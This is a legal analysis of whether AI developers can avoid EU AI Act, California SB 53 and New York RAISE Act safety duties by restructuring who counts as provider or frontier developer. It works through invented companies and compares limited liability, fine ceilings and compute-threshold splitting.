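# Can AI developers shed safety obligations by restructuring who counts as the provider?

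## Roles, limited liability and five ways to restructure

AI safety laws require companies to test powerful AI models, publish how they manage the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 note by the law firm Wiley. These laws assign duties to whoever fits a defined role. In the EU the central role is the provider, which is the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. In California and New York it is the frontier developer, the person that trained, or began training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

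A company that wants fewer duties might therefore try to change who counts as the provider. It could set up a subsidiary to sell the model, let another firm put its brand on it, or sell the model outright. If the new provider has little money and no control over the model, the duties fall to a company that can neither perform them nor pay for failing to. Whether a developer can do this depends partly on the new AI statutes and partly on much older company law.

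### Why duties attach to roles

Several companies usually stand between a trained model and the person who uses it. One trains the model. Another, called a downstream modifier, may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Others build the model into products and sell them. If a law told all of them to manage the risk, each could assume that someone else had done it. The AI Act's drafters wrote that they spelled out the roles to provide legal certainty and make compliance easier (*Recital 83*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A recital is one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. One company may hold several roles at once, and it then owes the duties of all of them. For high-risk systems, the drafters deliberately loosened the link between making a system and answering for it. They wanted one specific person to take responsibility,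 whether or not that person designed the system (*Recital 79 Specification of the provider*, ai-act-law.eu).

Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category without some way to tell what belongs in it. This is another reason legislators like tests that an official can check, such as whose name is on the product or how many operations went into training. Bullock and colleagues also note that training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can stop serving its purpose. A trademark is also a proxy, since it usually belongs to the company that runs the model but doesn't have to.

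A company's safety duties depend heavily on its role. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and a copyright policy. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and protect it against cyberattack. A company that only builds on the model has none of these duties, though it may have others for its own product. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how obligations pass down the supply chain through mandatory information flows and cooperation. The rest of the chain therefore depends on the provider's work, and a provider that knows little about its model can pass on little information. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires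 frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Role definitions like these are allocation rules, which determine who in a supply chain or corporate group owes a legal duty or pays for harm. Company law contains another allocation rule, limited liability, which often has the opposite effect.

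### Limited liability, and companies that cannot pay

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Limited liability means that its owners are not responsible for its debts. A shareholder who put in €1,000 can lose at most €1,000, however much the company owes. This also applies when the only shareholder is another company, so a parent can own all of a subsidiary, choose its directors and collect its profits, and normally still owe nothing to the subsidiary's creditors. A court can make an exception and order the owner to pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

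The usual case for limited liability is that it helps companies raise money. People fund risky ventures more readily when they can't lose their homes if the venture fails. They don't need to watch the managers every day or check whether the other shareholders can afford to share a loss. A share is worth the same whoever holds it, so strangers can trade it. A lender who dislikes the arrangement can charge more interest or require the owner to guarantee the loan.

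Some of this reasoning fits AI accidents badly. The victim of a cyberattack never bargained with the company behind the model and could not have asked for a guarantee. A parent that owns and runs its subsidiary is also not much like a small investor who can't be expected to supervise anyone. These objections have not displaced the default rule, but they are why people keep arguing about its reach. *Reining in Big Tech Corporations* (Watson, 2026) argues that corporations are artificial entities that states create and empower, rather than private contracts. The powers it lists include legal personhood, entity shielding (the owners' own creditors cannot seize the company's assets) and capital lock-in (investors cannot pull their money out at will). On that view, limited liability would also be granted by the state, and a legislature could attach conditions to it.

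Capital lock-in is less reassuring inside a corporate group, because a sole owner decides how much money goes into a subsidiary and, within legal limits, how much comes out as dividends. A company is thinly capitalised when its assets and insurance are small compared with the harm its activity could cause, and in a group this is often deliberate.

Such a company may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages or fines that a court or regulator could order. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) applies this point to AI developers. A court can take only what a company has, so the prospect of damages gives the company no financial reason to guard against harm beyond its capitalisation. The paper describes regulation that requires precautions in advance as the obvious supplement. Such regulation helps only to the extent that the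 regulator has a sanction that deters the company. Fines have the same limit as damages, but an order to take the model off the market can deter a company that cannot pay, and the European Commission has the power to issue one as well as to impose fines.

Older areas of law deal with defendants who can't pay in two other ways. A financial responsibility requirement makes a company show that it has assets, insurance or a bond before it may carry on a risky activity. Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties, which helps when at least one of them can pay it.

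### Duty, bill and ability

People tend to use "shifting liability" to mean several things at once: moving the duty to do safety work, the responsibility for paying fines and damages, or the practical ability to carry out the duty. A restructuring can move any of these without the others.

The duty is the legal obligation to evaluate the model, document it, report incidents and so on. A company can hire someone else to do the work and still owe the duty, much as an employer that outsources payroll still has to pay its staff.

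Separate rules determine who pays damages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the word "provider", cover only the AI Act and not other EU laws, such as those on liability. A developer could therefore show that it is not the provider and still face a damages claim from the people its model hurt. Contracts can also change who pays. A reseller might promise to reimburse a developer for any claim, but it can pay only as much as its assets allow.

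The ability is control of the model, meaning the practical power to decide how it is trained, changed, released, monitored and withdrawn. Much of that power goes with the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Whoever holds them can retrain the model or switch it off, while a customer who reaches it through an application programming interface (API) can only send requests and perhaps order some fine-tuning. When it is unclear whether the original provider or a downstream company has modified a model, the European Commission considers that control over the weights may be an important factor. A recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, mentions providers "retaining effective control" of a system through a platform or web interface, for whom reasonable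 safeguards could include following up misuse. New York's lawmakers made an allowance for developers without such control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes agreed wording that lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified. The allowance does not cover models modified by an affiliate, meaning a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, such as a parent or subsidiary.

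Of the three, a developer would probably lose the most by transferring the ability to do the safety work, because it would have to hand over the model, which is its product. The likelier problem is that it transfers the duty and the liability but keeps the ability. Then another company must evaluate a model whose internals it has never been able to examine, while the developer decides how much to spend on safety without expecting to pay for an accident.

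### Parent, Seller and Reseller

The example used throughout involves three invented companies. Parent trains a large general-purpose model and holds its weights. Seller is Parent's wholly owned subsidiary. Reseller is an independent company with different owners. The model could cause €2 billion of harm in a single accident, well above the $1 billion of property damage at which a risk can count as catastrophic in California.

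| Company | Relation to the model | Size | Assets as a share of the €2 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Trained it, holds the weights | €20 billion yearly revenue | Not specified; the harm equals a tenth of one year's revenue |
| Seller | Parent's subsidiary, sells access | €50 million assets, €10 million yearly revenue | 2.5% |
| Reseller | Independent, sells to its own customers | €5 million assets | 0.25% |

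Without insurance or outside help, €50 million of harm would ruin Seller, and €2 billion would leave it no worse off. Restructuring can also lower the maximum fine. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €600 million based on Parent's revenue, but €15 million based on Seller's alone, because 3% of Seller's revenue is only €300,000. Which ceiling applies depends on whether the regulator counts the revenue of the single company or of the undertaking, EU law's term for an economic unit that can include several legally separate companies. Even €15 million would be three times everything Reseller owns.

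### Five restructurings

(A) Seller becomes the named provider. Parent continues to train the model and keeps the weights on its own servers. Seller puts the model on the European market under its own name, signs the documentation and deals with the regulator. Parent would argue that Seller "has developed" the model under the EU definition, with Parent as its contractor. Parent still owns Seller and collects the profits.

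(B) Reseller markets the model under its own brand. Customers sign up with Reseller and never see Parent's name, but each of their requests goes through an API to Parent's servers. Under *Recital 84* of the AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's online copy, a third party that puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market counts as a provider, though contracts may allocate the obligations otherwise. Reseller, which takes on the provider role here, is outside Parent's corporate group, so Parent can direct it only through their contract.

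(C) Parent sells the weights to Reseller after training and licenses them back. Reseller cannot afford the model outright, so it pays in instalments out of the licence fees that Parent owes it. Reseller now owns the model on paper, while Parent runs and improves it as a licensee. The RAISE bill, as the New York State Senate published it in 2025, had a clause for a person who transfers full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and keeps none. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that the recipient would then become the "large developer" and take on the duties. That clause described a clean sale, whereas Parent keeps a licence. Lawmakers have since repealed and replaced the article that contained it, in the 2026 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

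(D) Parent excludes a territory. Its licence forbids any distribution or use of the model in the EU. Reseller obtains the model elsewhere, builds it into a product and sells it in the EU. Parent's position is that Reseller has become the provider there. The idea comes from the Commission's guidelines, which provide for a developer that has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". *Are You a GPAI Model Provider*, a November 2025 note from the law firm Weil, advises American developers who want to stay outside the AI Act to make sure their contracts specifically exclude use in the EU.

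(E) The companies split the training, or the later modification, so that none of them crosses a compute threshold. Say the threshold is 10^26 operations. Parent trains a model with 8 × 10^25 and passes it to Seller, which trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has reached the threshold alone. Modifications can be split in the same way. In the EU, the Commission's indicative test is whether a downstream modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, three companies could each add 1.5 × 10^25 and stay below a third, though together they would add three quarters of the original compute.

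Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating developers whose spending exceeds a threshold, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They concede that a developer might try to avoid this threshold too by splitting its spending among several corporate entities. They expect such attempts to be easy to spot, because so few companies work at the frontier, and think existing doctrines such as veil piercing and common-control tests could deal with them.

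Parent may restructure without intending to escape any obligation. Corporate groups commonly put intellectual property in one company and license it to the others for tax reasons, which on paper looks much like restructuring C. Lenders prefer valuable assets to be held in a separate company, out of reach of the group's other creditors. A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there, with an exception for some open-source models, and a local subsidiary is a natural choice. Some developers have layered structures for governance reasons. Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on corporate law and AI, describes the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI's for-profit business and the trust that may elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

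Financing can also make it unclear who controls an AI developer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* describes how Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, its exclusive supply of computing power and its exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, but not de facto control.

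## What the EU AI Act says

The AI Act regulates both models and systems, and a restructuring can shed obligations for one but not the other. A general-purpose model is the trained network itself. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. The heaviest duties for systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. One definition of "provider" covers both models and systems, but the rules on how the role passes from one company to another differ. Article 25 sets the rules for high-risk systems. The Act has very little on this for models, and most of the detail comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025.

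Those guidelines bind nobody outside the European Commission, which acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and will follow its own reading of them, so for now that reading matters most.

### Who is a provider

The definition in Article 3(3) has three elements: development, placing on the market, and the provider's own name or trademark. *Article 101*, a page in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act, includes the full wording, which also covers public bodies and models that a company gives away free. The definition does not mention corporate groups. Parent and Seller are separate legal persons, so either could be the provider.

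A company can meet the development part of the definition of a provider without training anything. In one of the European Commission's examples, actor A is the provider because it has actor B develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market. The example doesn't depend on A's size or expertise, or on who ends up holding the weights. It fits a firm that orders a model from a contractor and specifies what to build. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, which isn't required to have any money. The provider may instead be the consortium itself, and the Commission would decide case by case.

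Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company can do this through an API, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app, or by using the model in an internal process that is essential to a service it offers to others. The Act applies wherever the company is located, according to the scope article as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because only the first supply counts, a developer that makes its model available to another company in the EU has, in the Commission's view, already placed the model on the market and is its provider. The other company may be the provider of any system it builds, but not of the model.

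The name or trademark matters less than the definition of provider suggests. When the Commission describes a developer supplying a model to another company in the EU, it does not consider whose name appears on the final product. This seems the better reading, because the developer normally signs the contract in its own name and the customer knows whose model it is buying. A court could still disagree and hold that a developer whose model appears only under a customer's brand has placed nothing on the market under its own name.

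### High-risk systems under Article 25

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, lists three ways in which another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

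Contracts can reallocate the obligations only in the first case.

The original provider then stops being a provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, made this duty more concrete. The original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. Legislators also made breaches of this duty subject to fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation. Without this help, a company like Reseller could not test the system it has just become responsible for.

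The original provider can easily avoid the duties to cooperate and share documentation, however. The paragraph does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, and a line in the terms of use might be enough. Read literally, this exception also removes the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. But it probably covers only the duties to cooperate and share documentation, since the rest of its wording is about those. A separate paragraph still requires a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. That paragraph applies to suppliers of general-purpose models even if their models are open-source.

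Responsibility can therefore extend back up the supply chain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, points out that companies with no high-risk business of their own may have to help a customer comply with the high-risk rules. CERRE adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. That makes it harder to know when a customer has changed the purpose and become the provider.

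Article 25 does not apply yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says in its recitals that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

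### Authorised representatives

A developer based outside the EU keeps its obligations as provider when it appoints an authorised representative there. Under Article 54, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation and met its obligations. It also keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Regulators may contact the representative instead of the provider, but the article on fines for model providers does not mention representatives.

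The representative must also end its mandate and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act. Article 54 does not require the representative to be independent, so Parent could appoint Seller, which would then have to report its own owner. Restructuring A removes even this safeguard, because nobody has to appoint a representative if Seller is itself the provider and is established in the EU.

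### Modified models and the one-third test

The European Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the first long phase of training, which builds the model's general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same life cycle, before and after release. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. A developer therefore can't escape these duties by having a contractor fine-tune the model and calling the result new. The rule can also help developers, because providers of models first supplied before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this grace period covers the model's whole life cycle.

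The Commission describes downstream modifiers as distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

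In the earlier example, where the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, and a modification of 1.5 × 10^25 stays below it. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fallback applies:

| Original model | Fallback threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | One third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Without systemic risk | One third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations |

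If the original developer doesn't tell customers how much compute it used to train the model, their threshold in this example is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25. The same modification is then four and a half times the threshold, and the company that made it is a provider. The original developer therefore has some influence over who counts as a provider. The effect is mostly theoretical so far, because the European Commission thinks few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

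A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it used. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, which the guidelines do not explicitly limit to its own changes. The original provider keeps its duties for the original model, so the law firm Slaughter and May warns in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that both companies may need to comply.

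The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This seems to imply that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, but the Commission does not say so.

The rules for counting compute also affect attempts to split training. A company that starts from existing weights must include the compute that went into them when it checks whether its model exceeds 10^25. It must also include compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not have to include the compute used to train a teacher model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. One company could therefore train a very large teacher, keep it off the market, and let a second company distil it into a product that stays below the threshold.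 The Commission could still designate the smaller model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, but only if it became aware of the model.

### Developers that exclude the EU

If a developer supplies its model to a company outside the EU, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once that company builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The developer is normally the provider, even though it has sold nothing in the EU itself.

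The exception, on which restructuring D relies, applies when a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including the integration of its model into systems meant for the EU market. The company that built and sold the product is then the provider of both the model and the system. The guidelines do not require this company to be able to evaluate the model, or the developer to take any steps to enforce the exclusion.

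This rule is hard to reconcile with the definition of provider in Article 3(3), because a company that integrates a finished model into its product has neither developed the model nor had anyone develop it. If the Court of Justice held the Commission to the definition, either the exclusion would fail and the developer would be the provider, or the model would have no provider. The Commission evidently wanted to avoid the second result, since its stated aim is that all general-purpose models used in the EU should comply with the Act.

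### Restructurings A to E

Because models and high-risk systems have different rules, each restructuring has two results.

| Restructuring | Duties for the model | Duties for a high-risk system built on it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Seller is the named provider | Unclear; may move to Seller | Fall on Seller if it has the system developed and markets it |
| B. Reseller uses its own brand | Stay with Parent | Move to Reseller unless a contract allocates them otherwise |
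| C. Parent sells the weights and licenses them back | Stay with Parent in most versions | Do not depend on who owns the weights |
| D. Parent excludes the EU | Move to Reseller if the exclusion is real | Fall on Reseller |
| E. Companies split the training | Stay with Parent if Seller acts on its behalf; otherwise may be shared | Depend on who markets or substantially modifies the system |
| E. Companies split the modifications | Stay with the original provider; the modifiers probably take on none | Depend on who markets or substantially modifies the system |

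A is the hardest case to decide. If Seller signs a development contract before training starts, pays for the work and then launches the model under its own name, the arrangement looks very much like the Commission's example of one actor commissioning a model from another. If Parent trains the model on its own initiative and brings Seller in later, Parent looks more like a developer supplying a company in the EU, and so like the provider. Parents usually instruct their subsidiaries, so the Commission could argue that a contract in which Seller commissions work from Parent is a fiction. But the guidelines have no example involving two companies in one group. Parent's lawyers can also improve its position considerably by preparing the paperwork early enough.

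Under B, Parent remains the model's provider. Parent first supplies the model when it gives Reseller access through the API, and a new brand does not change that. The rebranding rule in Article 25 covers only high-risk systems. The Act's definitions of distributor and importer, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, cover companies that handle AI systems, not models. A company that resells access to a model without building or changing anything therefore has no obvious role under the Act's rules for models.

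In C, Parent gains little by selling the weights, because ownership is not part of the definition. If Parent has already supplied the model in the EU, a later sale does not undo that first supply, and the model counts as the same one for the rest of its life cycle. If Parent sells the weights to Reseller in the EU before any launch, the sale itself looks like the first supply. If Parent sells them elsewhere and Reseller then builds them into a product for the EU, Parent is still the provider unless it has excluded the EU. Parent could hardly claim to have excluded the EU while running the model for European customers under its licence. The guidelines have no example of a sale outside the EU after which Reseller offers the bare model in the EU under its own name, so that case is unclear.

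The guidelines come closest to endorsing restructuring D. On the Commission's reading, a company with €5 million in assets becomes responsible for evaluating a frontier model that it did not train. Parent would not even have to give it the documentation that model providers owe to companies building on their models, because Parent would no longer be the model's provider. But it is hard to see how the exclusion is unequivocal if Parent's own servers answer requests that it knows come from the EU, or if Parent finds out that Reseller is breaking the licence and keeps collecting the fees.

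For split training, E fails under the EU's compute threshold. The original example uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and Parent's 8 × 10^25 is already eight times the EU's 10^25. If all the figures were scaled down by ten, Parent would use 8 × 10^24 and Seller 4 × 10^24, but Seller would have to count the compute it inherited from Parent, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 would still exceed the EU threshold. Seller's share is also half of Parent's, which is more than a third, so if Seller is a genuinely separate modifier, it becomes the provider of the modified model. If it acts on Parent's behalf, its work belongs to the life cycle of Parent's model.

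A developer has a better chance if the modification is split among several companies. If three companies each add 1.5 × 10^25 operations to a model that took 6 × 10^25, each stays below the one-third threshold of 2 × 10^25, and the guidelines contain no rule for adding their work together. The third company might also argue that its threshold is 3 × 10^25, because the model it started from had already taken 9 × 10^25 operations. The one-third test is only indicative, however, so the Commission could still find that one of the changes was significant on its own. Splitting the work works better among unrelated companies than among subsidiaries, because companies under Parent's direction are more likely to be acting on its behalf.

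### Corporate groups and circumvention

The Act appears to have no general anti-circumvention clause, meaning a rule that lets a regulator disregard an arrangement made to escape the law. The Digital Markets Act, which covers large online platforms, has one. The AI Act's provisions on the definition of a provider, the supply chain, representatives and fines contain no such clause, and the Digital Omnibus did not add one. The Commission would instead have to prove its case under the Act's definitions, for example by showing that Seller did not really have the model developed, or that a supposedly independent modifier was working for Parent.

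Legislators considered corporate groups when they amended Article 75. In the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and its underlying model. The same applies if the developers were "providers forming part of the same undertaking", with exceptions such as systems provided by police and border authorities. This rule decides which authority is in charge, so a group cannot split its supervision between regulators merely by putting the model in one company and the chatbot in another. It does not make the two companies one provider, and the plural "providers" suggests, if anything, that companies in the same undertaking can be separate providers.

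Ownership also matters under other provisions. Under the amended Article 63, small companies may use a simplified quality management system only if they have no partner or linked enterprises, which rules out a small subsidiary of a large developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluating models and fining their providers, requires the Commission to consider shared ownership, governance and management when it decides whether an outside expert is independent of a provider. A developer's lawyer could cite these provisions to argue that the silence elsewhere is deliberate, because the lawmakers said so when they wanted a whole group to be considered.

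### The ceiling on fines

The lack of any reference to corporate groups matters most for the limits on fines. The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the consolidated text, sets the maximum fine at the higher of €15 million and 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, without mentioning groups or undertakings. If only a subsidiary's own turnover counts, its maximum fine is €15 million whenever that turnover is below €500 million.

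Using Seller's turnover instead of the group's therefore cuts the ceiling by a factor of 40, from €600 million to €15 million. The Commission could point out that the same article requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and that €15 million would hardly dissuade a group of this size. The Commission can use that requirement to interpret the ceiling, but not to exceed it. Whether "provider" can include the rest of the group when the Commission calculates turnover depends on case law from other fields, mainly competition law.

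A higher ceiling on fines would not solve the problem of collecting them. Seller has assets of €50 million, so the Commission could recover at most that much of a €600 million fine against Seller alone. To collect the rest, it would need to make Parent liable as well. The implementing regulation has no rule on parent companies or on what happens when a provider's owners sell it, merge it or wind it up. It gives the Commission five years from the conduct to fine "a specific provider", with extensions if the Commission takes investigative steps in that time.

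Seller could face the same maximum fine for withholding information or refusing access to the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for these failures, but the consolidated article has no such tier.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Several of the Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, including the power to fine them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can also demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Under the implementing regulation, access may extend to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has preliminary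 evidence of an infringement.

The Commission directs these orders at the provider, but in A, Seller could not hand over weights on Parent's servers unless Parent agreed. If Parent refused, Seller would be the company in breach. An order to withdraw the model would still hurt Parent. The group would lose its European sales whichever company the order named, whereas a fine would be much easier to contain inside a subsidiary.

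The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have checked which rules apply to them, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative.

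It is not yet publicly clear how the Office decides which company in a group is the provider. It probably starts with what the companies have told it, since a provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and many have also signed the voluntary code of practice. In restructuring A, those documents would all carry Seller's name. The Office might learn otherwise through its whistleblower tool or from companies that build systems on a model, which can report its provider for breaking the rules under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). To check who really commissioned a training run, the Office would have to read a private group's contracts and internal messages, and it has few people to do that. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by Pour Demain,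 a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

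## What California's and New York's laws say

California and New York place their duties on whoever trains the model, so a developer gains less there than in the EU by putting another company's name on it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trained a model or initiated its training and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the 10^26 threshold. The definition does not depend on selling, branding or ownership. New York's lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has almost the same definition.

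A company that has trained a model can't change that fact by contract, and neither law has a rule that ends its status as a developer when it stops offering the model or gives up the weights. To avoid that status, a company therefore has to arrange, before training starts, for someone else to do the training.

### Which companies owe the duties

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also follow its published risk framework, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of the risks from using its models internally. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue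 in the previous calendar year.

Affiliates matter only for this revenue test, which determines how heavy a developer's duties are. If Parent moved its training to Seller, Seller would be a large frontier developer, because Parent's €20 billion in revenue would count along with Seller's own €10 million. But the duties bind only the company that fits the definition of frontier developer, so Seller alone would owe the framework and the reports, and the attorney general could seek penalties only from Seller.

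Both laws limit their main civil penalties to large frontier developers, so the revenue test also determines whether those penalties apply. A small independent company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report, but neither law sets a penalty for failing to do so. Without the rule on affiliates, a group could escape both the heavier duties and the penalties by training in a company with little revenue. A group could still try this with a company that it influences but does not control. Neither law defines control, so it is unclear how a court would treat an arrangement like Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

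### Groups acting in concert

New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". California's legislators used the same phrase in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but the state's SB 53 does not define "person".

If Parent and Seller train a model together, New York's attorney general could argue that the two companies are one legal person and that this person is the frontier developer. Parent could reply that lawmakers would hardly have needed to add affiliates' revenue if affiliates were already part of the same person. A court might settle on a narrower reading, in which companies form a group when they coordinate the training itself, not merely because they share an owner. It would also have to decide which member files the documents and pays the penalties, since the law doesn't specify this. The law has not taken effect, so no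 court has considered these questions.

### Adding up the compute

The phrase could matter most when companies split the training, as in restructuring E. Both laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies", so Parent's and Seller's combined 1.2 × 10^26 operations make the finished model a frontier model. But a frontier developer must be a person who has used enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. Read literally, California's law could leave a frontier model without a frontier developer.

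The wording probably has a good purpose. Suppose a startup takes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result is a frontier model, and if the startup had to count the compute it inherited, it would become a frontier developer by adding half a percent more compute. California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

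When Parent and Seller belong to the same corporate group, New York regulators can treat them as a group acting in concert. Regulators in either state can also argue that Parent initiated the whole training run and intended to use all 1.2 × 10^26 operations, especially if it paid for Seller's share. California's courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes, while New York's law has no such instruction. None of this would work against an unrelated company that takes Parent's model and trains it further for its own reasons.

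Splitting the modifications among several companies may work even better. In the earlier example with three modifiers, the finished model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. But if each modifier counts only the original run and its own work, its total is 7.5 × 10^25, and arguably nobody has made a frontier model.

Distillation is another way to stay below the threshold, as it is in the EU. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 replacement has no such rule, and neither does SB 53. If Parent kept the teacher model in-house and Seller sold the distilled one, Parent would still have its duties for the teacher, including those on internal use. But if the distilled model stayed below 10^26 operations, nobody would have to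 publish a transparency report on the model customers use.

### Restructurings A to E

| Restructuring | Who is the frontier developer | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A. Seller is the named provider | Parent | None unless Seller also does the training |
| B. Reseller uses its own brand | Parent | Little |
| C. Parent sells the weights and licenses them back | Parent | Whether Parent's duties would survive a clean sale |
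| D. Parent excludes a territory | Parent | Whether New York's law applies if the exclusion works |
| E. Parent and Seller split the training | Perhaps nobody in California; probably both as a group in New York | Whose compute counts |
| E. Unrelated companies split the modifications | Probably nobody | Whether the finished model is a frontier model |

Under A, putting Seller's name on the model doesn't change Parent's status as a frontier developer. A contract in which Seller commissions the training might make Seller the provider in the EU. Under the state laws, it could make Seller a frontier developer too, since Seller might then have initiated the training, but Parent would remain one because it carried the training out. Parent might also argue that it hasn't deployed the model, because deployment means making it available to a third party and Seller is its subsidiary. That argument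 is weak while Parent's servers run the model for Seller's customers, who are third parties.

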